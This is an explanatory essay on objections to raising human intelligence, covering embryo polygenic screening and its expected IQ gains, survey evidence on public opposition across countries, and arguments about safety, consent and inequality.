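# Objections to increasing human intelligence, and the claim that humanity should not be replaced

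## What does raising human intelligence mean, and what are the two kinds of objection?

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises the mental abilities of a healthy person, as opposed to treating an illness. Stimulant drugs are a familiar example. Since 2019, companies have also sold a genetic test that lets couples going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) rank their embryos, and some companies now offer rankings by predicted intelligence. People who think humans should be free to go well past their present limits usually call themselves transhumanists. Some of their critics worry only about safety and fairness. Others, usually called bioconservatives, believe that human nature has a worth that enhancement would damage even if everything went to plan. Much the same disagreement arises over the possibility that enhanced humans or artificial minds might one day replace humanity.

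### Three meanings of "intelligence"

In its narrowest sense, intelligence is a score on a test. Test-makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. An IQ is therefore a kind of rank. If everybody improved by the same amount, test-makers would reset the average to 100, even though people would be solving harder problems.

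In a broader sense, intelligence is the general ability to work out how to reach one's goals in unfamiliar circumstances. IQ tests estimate this ability imperfectly in humans, and it makes sense to ascribe it to animals and machines too. Intelligence can also mean understanding why things are as they are, and perhaps what is worth doing. This sense is broader still, or at least different, because someone can be very good at reaching goals and have little idea whether those goals are worth pursuing.

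Arguments about enhancement tend to start with one of these senses of intelligence and end with another. Companies that screen embryos predict test scores. Fears about clever people building dangerous things concern problem-solving, and the grandest hopes for enhancement concern understanding. Evidence that a method raises test scores by a few points is only indirectly relevant to those fears and hopes.

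### The routes and their present state

Students and office workers take modafinil, which regulators approved for narcolepsy, or Ritalin, approved for attention deficit disorder, to help them concentrate. Pew Research Center's 2016 overview, *Human Enhancement*, described the gains in focus and memory as relatively modest. A "smart pill" that raises IQ was predicted at the time but still does not exist.

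Companies also sell embryo screening. A clinic fertilises several eggs, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and a company computes a polygenic score for each embryo, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) traces the market to Genomic Prediction, which opened it in 2019. It reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, in addition to around $15,000 or more for an IVF cycle, and that Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000. One Nucleus customer told CBS News that she had spent roughly $10,000 on the screening (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 percent of people in an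 American study were willing to screen for non-medical traits.

In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic selection is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also discourages using it for traits like intelligence. Britain, Germany and France ban it, though the bans have loopholes (Live Science, 2026).

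Gene editing, which would alter an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos, is hypothetical as a way of raising intelligence. In June 2026, a Columbia University team described a gentler editing technique in a preprint, a paper that other scientists have not yet reviewed. It did far less damage to the chromosomes of early human embryos than earlier experiments had done. Dieter Egli, who led the work, told D'Agostino's readers that the technique is not ready for reproductive use. Raising intelligence would also require changing a great many genetic variants at once, because intelligence depends on thousands of them. In SynBioBeta's interview *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, says he expects such editing to be "quite a few years away".

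Surgeons have given paralysed patients brain implants to restore some movement, and retinal implants have given blind patients partial sight. An implant that makes a healthy person think better is still hypothetical.

AI is an alternative to raising human intelligence. It supplies problem-solving, and possibly understanding, without making people themselves more intelligent, and anyone can already buy access to it. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, used this rivalry as a sales pitch when he launched a new set of models, Vitruvian, in September 2026: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too."

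### How much does choosing an embryo add?

Embryo screening is the only genetic route whose effect we can estimate today. The effect is how much more intelligent a couple with *n* embryos should expect their child to be if they implant the one with the highest score for intelligence instead of picking at random.

The answer depends on how good the score is. Write R² for the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score explains, so that R² = 0.05 means a twentieth of it. The part of IQ that the score predicts then has a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points among unrelated people. Embryos of the same two parents differ less than strangers do, with about half the genetic variance, and so R² has to be halved before taking the root. The rest is a fact about bell curves. The highest of five random draws lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest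 of ten lies 1.54 above it. Calling that number i(n), we get:

expected gain ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos and R² = 0.05, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. With R² = 0.16, it is 1.54 × 15 × √0.08, or about 6.5 points. The larger R² comes from *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint on a commercial score that explained 16.4 percent of the variance on a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British research database.

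| R² | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 0.16 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 0.33 | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 1.00 (perfect prediction) | 12.3 points | 16.3 points |

All of these figures depend on the score predicting as well between siblings as it does in the general population, and it may not. A score built by comparing unrelated people can pick up things that are not effects of the genes. If well-off families share certain variants, for instance, the score will count the effects of their money as effects of those variants. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why companies have to check their scores on siblings, who grow up in the same home. The preprint reports this check on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, where about 88 percent of the score's effect remained. That lowers the 6.5 points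 to a little under 6.

The estimate can also fairly be corrected upward. The Biobank's test is short and noisy, so a genetic score will explain more of a person's underlying ability than of their result on that test. Allowing for the noise raises the estimate for ten embryos to about 7 points. It is less certain whether any of this carries over to actual embryos, because most of the children are not yet born or are too young to test.

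*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that a Herasight scientist said in 2025 that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points. At R² = 0.16, a couple would need between 35 and 40 embryos to expect that much. With ten embryos, they would need a score explaining about 30 percent of the variance. That is close to the 33 percent that *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, used for its upper bound, which was also 9 points. "Up to" is defensible on generous assumptions, since the formula gives almost 9 points with the noise-corrected score and twenty embryos. But a typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, and with five the expected gain is between 5 and 6 points, even using the noise-corrected score.

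Nucleus advertised 14 points for Vitruvian. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. No clinic would choose to implant the worst embryo, so the sensible comparison is with an average one, which halves the figure to about 7, or about 5 for a couple with five embryos. The formula gives these halved figures for R² = 0.19, the accuracy Nucleus claims between siblings after adjusting for test noise. They are about double the estimates published in *Cell* in 2019, which were 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

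Even the halved figures may be high. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, objected that Nucleus's calculation wrongly assumes that people do not choose partners of similar ability to themselves. When parents resemble each other genetically, their embryos vary less relative to the population, so there is less to choose between. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports his further complaint that the assumption contradicts the paper on which the calculation is based. On 11 September 2026 the American advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog had a point, because the score does not capture most of the difference in IQ between siblings, and in any one family the embryo left in the freezer might well have grown into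 the cleverer child.

A gain of 5 or 7 points is modest enhancement, because it moves an average child to a level that many millions of people have already reached. Radical enhancement would take abilities far beyond what any human being has had. One round of choosing among ten embryos cannot do that, since the last row of the table shows that even a perfect score would add only about 16 points. If laboratories learned to make eggs from ordinary body cells and a couple could choose among a thousand embryos, the gain at R² = 0.16 would be roughly 14 points, only twice the gain from ten embryos. Radical enhancement would have to come from extensive editing, many rounds of selection, or machinery.

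Modest gains across a population can greatly increase the number of very able people. If a whole society's IQ rose by 6.5 points, the share of people above what is now 145 would go from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 195. Anyone who objects to radical enhancement because of what very able people might do should probably consider modest enhancement too, if enough people use it.

### Objections from consequences and objections from worth

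Some objections predict that more intelligence would turn out badly. Pew Research Center collected several: enhanced people might lack compassion for those who could not afford the treatment, the gap between rich and poor might widen, and altering genes might have unforeseen effects. The geneticist Craig Venter raised this last concern, arguing that genes rarely have a single function. Another objection of this kind is that cleverer people would invent more dangerous technologies. Evidence or policy could in principle answer all of these predictions.

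Other objections would stand even if the predicted results were good. Some religious and philosophical critics worry that radical change would produce people who are no longer physically or psychologically human. They argue that humanity, or something in human nature, is worth keeping, and that losing it would be bad no matter how content or capable the successors were.

If a treatment raised intelligence, had no side effects, cost nothing and reached everyone on Earth, a critic concerned only about medical risk or inequality would have no reason to refuse it. A critic who still refused would have to be relying on something else, most likely a view about what humans are and why that matters. Someone with no attachment to humanity as such may also oppose enhancement purely because they expect it to lead to a catastrophe, and someone deeply attached to humanity may welcome a few extra points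 of IQ in the hope that they will help humanity survive.

Making a treatment safe, free and universal does not remove every bad consequence. Fechtel argues that selling screening puts pressure on parents, who must now ask whether they are doing enough for a child they have not yet conceived. Making screening free for everyone could easily increase that pressure. And insofar as people want intelligence to get ahead of others, a treatment that everybody receives does not give them what they want. To consider the objection from worth on its own, one therefore has to stipulate that no other harm follows either, which is hard to imagine. People who say they would still object may not believe the stipulation.

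An objection can also pass the test without being about humanity's worth in the relevant sense. In its 2008 instruction *Dignitas personae*, the Catholic Church condemned genetic diagnosis aimed at eliminating embryos because of their characteristics. A Catholic who accepts this will reject embryo screening for intelligence even if it is free and universal. But she will also reject screening for eye colour, because her objection is to how embryos are treated, and the instruction gives her no reason to refuse a pill that raises intelligence.

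The two kinds of objection need different replies. A government could address the complaint about inequality by paying for everyone's treatment, but this would not reassure a person who thinks the treatment destroys something of value. Good consequences might outweigh that person's objection, but they could not show that it is mistaken.

### Improving, selecting and replacing

"Making humans smarter" can describe three different acts. One is improving someone who already exists, with a drug or an implant. The same person exists before and after, can usually consent, and can say later whether it was a good idea.

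Parents who use embryo screening choose which possible child will exist, and the choice doesn't make any child smarter. When Sadeghi spoke of optimising an embryo's DNA, he misdescribed his own product, which leaves the DNA unchanged. "This is not changing the genes," Diana Chavkin, a fertility doctor who offers the Nucleus test, told CBS News. If the chosen child has an IQ of 107, she has not gained 7 points from being selected, because she would never have lived if her parents had decided otherwise. She can therefore hardly complain of having been selected, but nobody can justify the selection as a favour to her either. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Gene editing falls somewhere between improving and selecting. A small edit seems to alter an embryo that would have become a person anyway, but after a sweeping edit it may be unclear whether the same person results. The embryo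 cannot consent in either case.

Replacement means that humanity ends and other minds take its place. It may be gradual or sudden, and humans may choose it or have it forced on them. The successors might be artificial minds, or they might be posthumans, beings that descend from humans or are made by them and have capacities far beyond the human range. Pew Research Center found that some forecasters spoke of "humanity plus", people who are recognisably human but smarter and healthier, while others spoke of a "post-humanity" that might consist of conscious machines.

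An argument against one of these acts may not apply to the others. A person can think it wrong to discard embryos but not to take modafinil, or welcome both and still be appalled by the idea of a world without humans. One act can also gradually become another. Parents who choose a slightly cleverer child replace nobody, but if their descendants did the same for long enough, with editing and better scores, the result might be a population that no one alive today would recognise as human, even though no one ever decided to end humanity. Whether humanity would have been replaced, or would only have changed as it always has, depends on what one takes humanity to be.

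## How many people oppose it, and why?

The newest large study of public attitudes, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), surveyed 1,467 adults in the United States and 623 in China about choosing embryos during IVF. The journal reviewed and accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected data, so they could not adjust their hypotheses to fit the results. The results did not support two of the seven hypotheses.

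The researchers divided the Americans into two groups. They asked 735 people whether they would test their embryos for each of four attributes. The other 732 had no say about testing. They saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose between them. The press release for the study, Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, gives these results:

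| Attribute | Would test for it | How much less often people chose an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

The Chinese respondents' answers followed the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps.

The press release has an odd title, since 65 percent of the first group said that they *would* test for low IQ. The researchers mean that people were less willing, on average, to test for the two non-medical attributes than for the two medical conditions. But those averages were about 61 and 67 percent, and heart disease accounts for the whole difference. More people would test for low IQ than for vision impairment. (This is the study behind Dolan's figure of 61 percent.)

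Edmond Awad, who led the study, thinks people are uneasy about asking for this kind of information but act on it once they have it, which psychologists call deliberate ignorance. He may be right, but the study can't establish this because different people answered the two questions. Perhaps the people who would refuse the test are also the ones who would ignore its results. The second group also had to choose an embryo, so even someone who thinks it wrong to select a child for intelligence might well have chosen the one with the better odds.

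The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their respondents were only imagining being at a clinic. The scenarios also presented a risk of low IQ in the same simple format as a risk of heart disease, which implied that scores for behavioural traits predict much better within families than they do. People might care less about a real score if they knew that choosing by it would add only five or six IQ points on average.

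### Ten years of surveys

Earlier surveys mostly found more opposition, though they asked about different things. In *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016), Pew Research Center asked 4,726 Americans about three hypothetical enhancements, including a brain chip that would greatly improve a healthy person's concentration. In 2018, Pew asked about editing a baby's genes for various purposes, including intelligence. Funk, Tyson and colleagues asked adults in 20 places, from Brazil to Japan, a similar question in *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020). Pew asked Americans about brain chips again in November 2021 for *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022).

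Academic researchers have concentrated on embryo screening. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked each respondent about one of three services: embryo screening, gene editing, or a course for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Respondents had to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 percent to 5 percent. They also had to assume that the two genetic services were safe and that they themselves were already having IVF. The course served as a comparison because it is a non-genetic way to pursue the same goal.

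*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (Haining, Toh and colleagues, 2025) repeated this survey in Singapore. Julian Savulescu, who argued that parents should select the child with the best prospects, is an author of the Singapore survey and the senior author of the August 2026 study. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans whether they approved of screening embryos for each of 12 diseases and 12 traits. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (January 2026) surveyed Muslim undergraduates.

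The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington, ran a poll on embryo genetic screening with the polling company YouGov in 2025. The main finding was that four in five people had "at least some concerns" about how the technology could be used, but EPPC's news release (2025) described these as "deep concerns". EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) suggests that Congress ban or limit the sale of tests that claim to predict an embryo's intelligence or appearance.

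| Survey | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2016 | 4,726 US adults | Would you want a brain chip that greatly improved your concentration? | 66% no, 32% yes |
| Pew Research Center, April–May 2018 | 2,537 US adults | Is it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to make it more intelligent? | 80% "too far", 19% appropriate |
| Funk and colleagues, October 2019–March 2020 | Adults in 20 places | The same, with "misusing technology" as the other answer | Median: 82% misuse, 14% appropriate |
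| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | US adults | Would widespread use of brain chips for quicker, more accurate thinking be good for society? | 56% bad idea, 13% good idea, 31% not sure |
| Meyer and colleagues, January 2022 | 6,823 US adults, in three groups | Would you use screening to improve your child's chance of a top college? | 38% more likely than not |
| Haining and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,438 Singaporeans, in three groups | The same, for a top university | 58% more likely than not |
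| Furrer and colleagues, published 2024 | 1,435 US adults | Do you approve of screening embryos for intelligence? | 36.9% yes, 40.5% no, 22.6% uncertain |
| EPPC, published November 2025 | 1,100 US adults | Are you concerned about how embryo screening could be used? | Four in five at least somewhat |
| *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, published January 2026 | Muslim undergraduates | Is polygenic embryo screening acceptable? | 55% no, 20.5% yes |

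### Why the totals differ

The share of Americans who object to using genetics to have more intelligent children varies widely between surveys. Pew found that 80 percent think editing a baby for intelligence goes too far, while Meyer and colleagues found that 17 percent think embryo screening is morally wrong.

Part of the difference comes from the answers people could choose. Pew offered two, "appropriate" and "taking technology too far", and nearly everyone picked one of them. Meyer and colleagues also let people say that gene editing was not a moral issue, or that they were unsure. In their survey, 29 percent called it morally wrong, 19 percent called it acceptable, 22 percent said it was not a moral issue and 30 percent were unsure. Many of the unsure would probably have chosen "too far" if those had been the only two options. Meyer's question also covered "medical and nonmedical traits"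 together, so some respondents may have been thinking of diseases. The two ways of asking produced equally different results in Singapore, where 62 percent told Funk and colleagues that editing for intelligence misuses technology, and 31 percent told Haining and colleagues that gene editing is morally wrong.

People are much more accepting of interventions that sound like medicine. In Pew's 2018 survey, 72 percent thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 2021, 77 percent favoured brain implants that would help paralysed people move, and 64 percent favoured implants to treat mental decline in old age. This probably helps explain why Awad and colleagues found so many people willing to screen. They asked about avoiding low IQ, which resembles a disability, while earlier researchers asked about selecting for high IQ. Awad and colleagues think this wording may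 account for much of the difference in results.

With only two embryos, rejecting the one with the higher chance of a low IQ can be the same act as choosing the one with the higher predicted IQ, so some of the difference is just framing. But a couple with ten embryos could set aside the worst one or two and choose among the rest at random, and they might sincerely say that they were avoiding a misfortune for their child without trying to get a clever one.

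People are also more willing to use screening than gene editing. Meyer and colleagues randomly assigned people to be asked about different services, so the groups are comparable. In the United States, people said they were on average 43 percent likely to use screening and 34 percent likely to use gene editing. In Singapore, the figures were 57 and 48 percent. For a free SAT course, they were 69 percent in the United States and 71 percent in Singapore, so many people would turn down even free lessons or were unsure whether they would take them.

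People can also approve of a technology without wanting to use it. Of the Americans surveyed by Furrer and colleagues, 72 percent approved of people using embryo screening in general, and 77.5 percent would vote to allow it. If they were already having IVF, 82 percent would be at least slightly interested in screening, but only 30 percent would probably or definitely consider going through IVF to get it. Interested people would pay a median of $1,000, less than half of what Orchid Health charges to screen a single embryo.

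Furrer and colleagues also asked whether people approved of screening embryos for behavioural traits, depending on its purpose. Approval was 47 percent if the parents only wanted to prepare for the child and 36 percent if they wanted to select an embryo. This can be reconciled with Awad, whose respondents seemed more comfortable using the information than asking for it. Furrer's respondents were judging other people's purposes, while half of Awad's were making a choice they couldn't avoid. Someone can disapprove of selection in general and still, given two embryos and their scores, prefer the one with the better score.

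### How firm are these opinions?

Furrer and colleagues ran an experiment on a second sample of 192 people. Everyone rated 13 possible concerns about embryo screening, such as its cost or its resemblance to eugenics, but half the people did so at the start of the survey and half at the end. Of those who rated the concerns last, 71 percent approved of embryo screening, compared with 43 percent of those who rated them first.

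That is a drop of 28 points in approval, although with fewer than a hundred people in each group, the true drop could plausibly be from about 14 to 41 points. Disapproval rose only from 10 percent (10 people) to 14 percent (13 people), while the share who neither approved nor disapproved rose from 19 to 43 percent. The two groups rated the concerns as about equally worrying, so the list probably reminded people of worries they already had, or would have had after a minute's thought, rather than giving them new ones. Furrer and colleagues admit that the list, which they presented without any benefits, may also have hinted at which answer they would respect.

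This experiment makes the EPPC poll hard to interpret. In Furrer's main sample, 92 percent of people were at least slightly worried by the most widely shared concern, but only 11 percent disapproved of embryo screening. A person with "at least some concerns" may oppose screening, but may just as easily be a potential customer who wants to know the details first. High approval in a survey is just as doubtful. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review of the science and ethics, warns that approval rates may reflect people's reactions to the general idea rather than their considered judgements.

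Opinions also shift with what other people do. Meyer and colleagues told some respondents that one in ten people in their position used the service, and told others that nine in ten did. The second group was 5 percentage points more willing to use embryo screening and 4 points more willing to use gene editing. These effects are small, but the two groups' information differed by only a single sentence. The paper also points to IVF, which most Americans objected to in a 1969 Harris poll. In 1978, one month after the first IVF baby was born, over 60 percent supported it. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, only 6 percent called it morally wrong.

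There is no good evidence that opinion about enhancement is moving the same way. If anything, Pew's figures on brain chips moved in the other direction, as the share who would not want one rose from 66 percent in 2016 to 78 percent in 2021. But Pew described the chip somewhat differently the second time, so the 12-point rise is weak evidence that people changed their minds. Polls on gene editing vary as much. Begley (2016), in *STAT-Harvard poll*, reported that most Americans opposed altering the genes of unborn babies even to prevent serious inherited diseases, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding two years later. She added that people's views were apparently not firm, which seems right.

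### Opinion outside the West

Most of these surveys are American. The best evidence from elsewhere comes from Funk and colleagues, because they asked everyone the same question. The share who thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to make it more intelligent was:

| Place | Appropriate | Misusing technology |
|---|---|---|
| India | 64% | 26% |
| Malaysia | 44% | 54% |
| Taiwan | 31% | 63% |
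| Singapore | 29% | 62% |
| Brazil | 27% | 68% |
| Russia | 18% | 76% |
| United States | 17% | 80% |
| South Korea | 15% | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 12% | 85% |
| Germany | 9% | 89% |
| Japan | 8% | 86% |

India was the only one of the 20 places where a majority approved. Japan had the lowest approval and South Korea was close to the United States, so Asians were not uniformly more accepting of enhancement than Westerners. Haining and colleagues suggest that Singaporeans are more accepting than Americans because of Confucian values, a commitment to education and "tiger-parenting" (pushing children to achieve and filling their time with lessons). These may be part of the reason, but one would expect them to have a similar effect in South Korea, where 83 percent called editing for intelligence a misuse of technology.

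### Who objects?

Religious people object more often than others, at least in the United States. In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 68 percent of highly religious Americans thought widespread brain chips would be bad for society, compared with 44 percent of the least religious. But many less religious people dislike enhancement too. In 2016, 55 percent of the least religious Americans said they would not want a brain chip, and even among atheists, the most willing group, only 58 percent said they would.

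Elsewhere the relationship with religion is less consistent. Most Indians pray every day, and most approve of editing for intelligence. Particular doctrines may matter more than how devout people are. Haining and colleagues found that Malays in Singapore, most of whom are Muslim, were on average 70 percent likely to use embryo screening but only 35 percent likely to use gene editing. They suggest that this is because Islam forbids people to alter God's creation to enhance it, and choosing an embryo doesn't alter it. They also suggest that Malays may want any advantage they can give their children because they are a marginalised minority in Singapore.

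The Malaysian students were also Muslim, and most of them rejected the screening that Singapore's Malays said they would use. One woman in that study thought screening meant going against Allah's will. A science student thought Muslims should accept the technology unless it conflicts with their religion, which leaves open whether it does. The two surveys used different questions, and students may not resemble the rest of their community, so the contrast is weak evidence that the two communities differ. Still, Muslims can evidently reach different conclusions about screening.

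Women are warier than men. In 2021, 61 percent of American women called widespread brain chips a bad idea and 6 percent a good one, compared with 50 percent and 20 percent of men. Women are more religious on average, but Pew Research Center found in its 2018 survey on gene editing that the difference between the sexes tended to persist after adjusting for religion. *A CRISPR New World*, a survey of 2,493 Americans about genetic modification, also found less support among women, and among older, less educated and more right-wing people.

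People with degrees are more willing to use these services, but a lack of scientific understanding probably doesn't fully explain the opposition. Americans with a degree told Meyer and colleagues that they were 48 percent likely to use embryo screening, compared with 40 percent for those without one. But in Pew's 2018 survey, people who did well on a science quiz were much more accepting of gene editing to prevent disease and hardly more accepting of gene editing for intelligence. Shai Carmi, a geneticist who studies embryo screening, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that researchers and health professionals are generally negative about it, unlike the public.

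### What reasons do they give?

When pollsters list possible bad effects, majorities expect most of them. In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 78 percent expected people to start using brain chips before anyone fully understood the health effects, and 57 percent expected a wider gap between rich and poor. About half thought hackers would often access people's information (52 percent) and chips would often cause unwanted changes to the brain (51 percent). Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common.

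Of these pessimists, 62 percent still expected the chips to make people more productive at work, and 59 percent expected more innovation and problem-solving. But only 24 percent expected people to make better decisions, while 31 percent expected worse ones. Many Americans apparently assume that a chip would make people better at solving problems but not at knowing what is worth doing. If so, it makes sense that the promise of faster thinking does not persuade them.

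In a 2016 survey, Pew Research Center asked the 37 percent of respondents who called brain chips morally unacceptable to explain why in their own words. Their answers reveal more about their motives than agreement with statements on a list, which is easy to give. Of these people, 21 percent said a chip would change God's plan, and some of them mentioned the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. Another 19 percent said it would disrupt nature, and 17 percent feared that powerful people would hack or control the chips. Others thought the technology unnecessary or unfair.

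Psychologists have looked for motives that people might not volunteer. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs to improve their own abilities or character. They first had people rate how fundamental various traits are to who someone is. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated kindness and empathy the most fundamental of 19 traits, and reflexes and rote memory the least. Mathematical ability and concentration were not far above the bottom.

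People were much more reluctant to take a pill for a trait they considered fundamental, and the worry they mentioned most was that they would no longer be authentically themselves. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they already are, interest in enhancing fundamental traits rose, and people no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental ones.

This research offers little support for the idea that people refuse to become more intelligent in order to protect their identity. People rated memory, mathematics and concentration among the traits least essential to themselves, and Pew's brain chip was supposed to improve concentration. Most of the reluctance in Pew's survey must therefore have another cause, and the chip itself is an obvious candidate. In 2021, 53 percent said that brain chips would be more acceptable if they didn't require surgery, and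 59 percent said the same if people could switch the effects on and off. The identity explanation might apply better to radical enhancement, since someone whose mind had grown far beyond the human range would presumably not keep the same personality.

Riis and colleagues also found that people who considered an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but not much more likely to want it for themselves. Similarly, in Meyer's survey, Americans under 35 were more willing than the full sample to use embryo screening (48 percent against 43), although the two groups' moral views were statistically indistinguishable. People can therefore refuse an enhancement without condemning it, so the 78 percent who would not want a brain chip may not all object to other people having one.

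### How much of the opposition is about worth?

No survey has measured objections from consequences and objections from worth separately, but it is possible to make a rough estimate.

Pew's open question gives the lower figures. Of those who called brain chips immoral, 40 percent appealed to God's plan or to nature, if nobody gave both answers. That is about 15 percent of all American adults. About 6 percent of adults called the chips immoral because they feared misuse, and adding those who mentioned unfairness would raise that figure. In the same survey, however, 51 percent of all adults agreed that a brain chip "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", and 63 percent agreed in 2021, when asked about a slightly different chip. If agreeing with that statement counts as an objection from worth, most Americans have one.

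It probably doesn't, at least not reliably. In 2016 more people said the chip crossed a line we should not cross (51 percent) than said it was morally unacceptable (37 percent). So at least 14 percent of adults agreed with the sentence but didn't call the chip morally unacceptable. Someone may also say "meddling with nature" as a prediction that interfering with complicated things tends to go wrong. The only other answer offered was that brain chips are "no different" from other ways of bettering ourselves, and people can reject that without thinking nature is sacred.

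In Meyer's survey, 7 percent of Americans called SAT courses morally wrong, 17 percent said so of embryo screening and 29 percent of gene editing. All three services have the same aim, and all three could favour the rich or put pressure on parents. The researchers also asked people to assume that the genetic services were safe. The 12-point gap between screening and editing therefore probably reflects an objection to altering genes as such, unless people didn't accept that assumption. Haining's survey found a similar gap of 11 points. The 10-point gap between SAT courses and screening in Meyer's survey may partly reflect concern for embryos, since 6 percent of respondents rejected IVF altogether.

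Both methods suggest that roughly 10 to 20 percent of Americans have a settled objection that does not depend on consequences. A larger group, perhaps most of the public, is uneasy for a mix of reasons, especially safety, misuse and inequality. Their answers change with the wording of the question, and many of them might accept a technology that had proved safe and was open to everyone. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people value humanity for its own sake, because someone can appeal to God's plan or the natural order without holding that view.

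Pew Research Center came closest to asking about an attachment to the human range when it varied how powerful a brain chip would be. It found that 47 percent of Americans thought the chip appropriate if it only let people perform at their own natural peak, 39 percent if it made them much better than that, and 30 percent if it took them far above any human known so far. An attachment to the human range would explain why approval falls, but so would a fear of what people with such minds might do to everyone else.

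## Would smarter people make the world more dangerous or more unequal?

### Safety and the child's consent

A child whose parents had her genes edited did not consent to the edit and cannot undo it, whereas an adult who dislikes the effects of modafinil can stop taking it. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, explains that doctors would have to edit an embryo very early for every cell to carry the change, so a mistake could affect the whole body. She considers CRISPR, the usual editing tool, too unreliable for this, and thinks regulators could not approve it today even if nobody had an ethical objection. Clinical trials would also be hard to design, since the risk would fall on children who do not exist yet.

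Even an accurate genetic edit might do harm. The philosopher Mark Walker suggested in Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?* that evolution has balanced several kinds of intelligence against one another, and that increasing one of them could upset the balance. This worry applies less to embryo screening, because the parents could have had the same child by chance.

Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, accept that it may be wise to wait until the expected benefits of gene editing outweigh the risks. They are less persuaded by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection about consent. Habermas argues that parents normally influence children through language, so a teenager can argue back and eventually break away, but she cannot argue with an edit to her genome. Bostrom and Roache reply that parents already do many irreversible things to children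 without discussing them first, such as taking folic acid during pregnancy or teaching a toddler a first language, which permanently shapes his brain. Nobody chooses their own genes, and a more intelligent child will be better able to carry out her plans.

This reply is convincing for general intelligence, which is useful for almost any plan, but less so for a narrow talent that the parents happen to admire. Parents who paid $40,000 for their daughter to have a high score may also expect something from her in return, though so do many parents who pay for expensive piano lessons.

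### The rich go first

At present prices, most customers for embryo screening will be well off, so their children will get its advantages as well as inherited wealth. IEET's *Smart Policy* cites an estimate that one extra IQ point is associated with 2.1 percent more income for men and 3.6 percent more for women. If that relationship were entirely causal, which it probably isn't, a gain of 6 points would raise a man's income by about 13 percent and a woman's by about 22 percent.

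The genetic part of the advantage fades unless the family renews it. Suppose screening gives a child 6 extra IQ points. If she has children with an average partner and doesn't use screening herself, they will keep about 3 of those points, and her grandchildren about 1.5. A genetic upper class would last only if families bought screening in every generation and married others who did the same. The gains would then add up to perhaps 30 points after five generations, if the scores kept working equally well. This is plausible, because rich people tend to marry each other.

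The geneticist Lee Silver feared that an enhanced elite would use its abilities to exploit everybody else and eventually become a separate species. It is very unlikely that they would become a separate species. According to Kornienko, two random people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA. A human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many, yet humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together. Editing all the thousands of variants that affect intelligence would hardly change the number of differences between two people. Kornienko concludes that a new species would require strict control over who had children with whom.

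But an elite can do great harm without being a separate species. Bostrom and Roache offer three reassurances. Existing biomedical enhancements tend to help people of low ability most, so they may reduce inequality. People would choose different amounts of enhancement, which would produce a continuum instead of two separate groups. And societies already contain groups that could come into conflict but often don't, such as men and women or the educated and uneducated.

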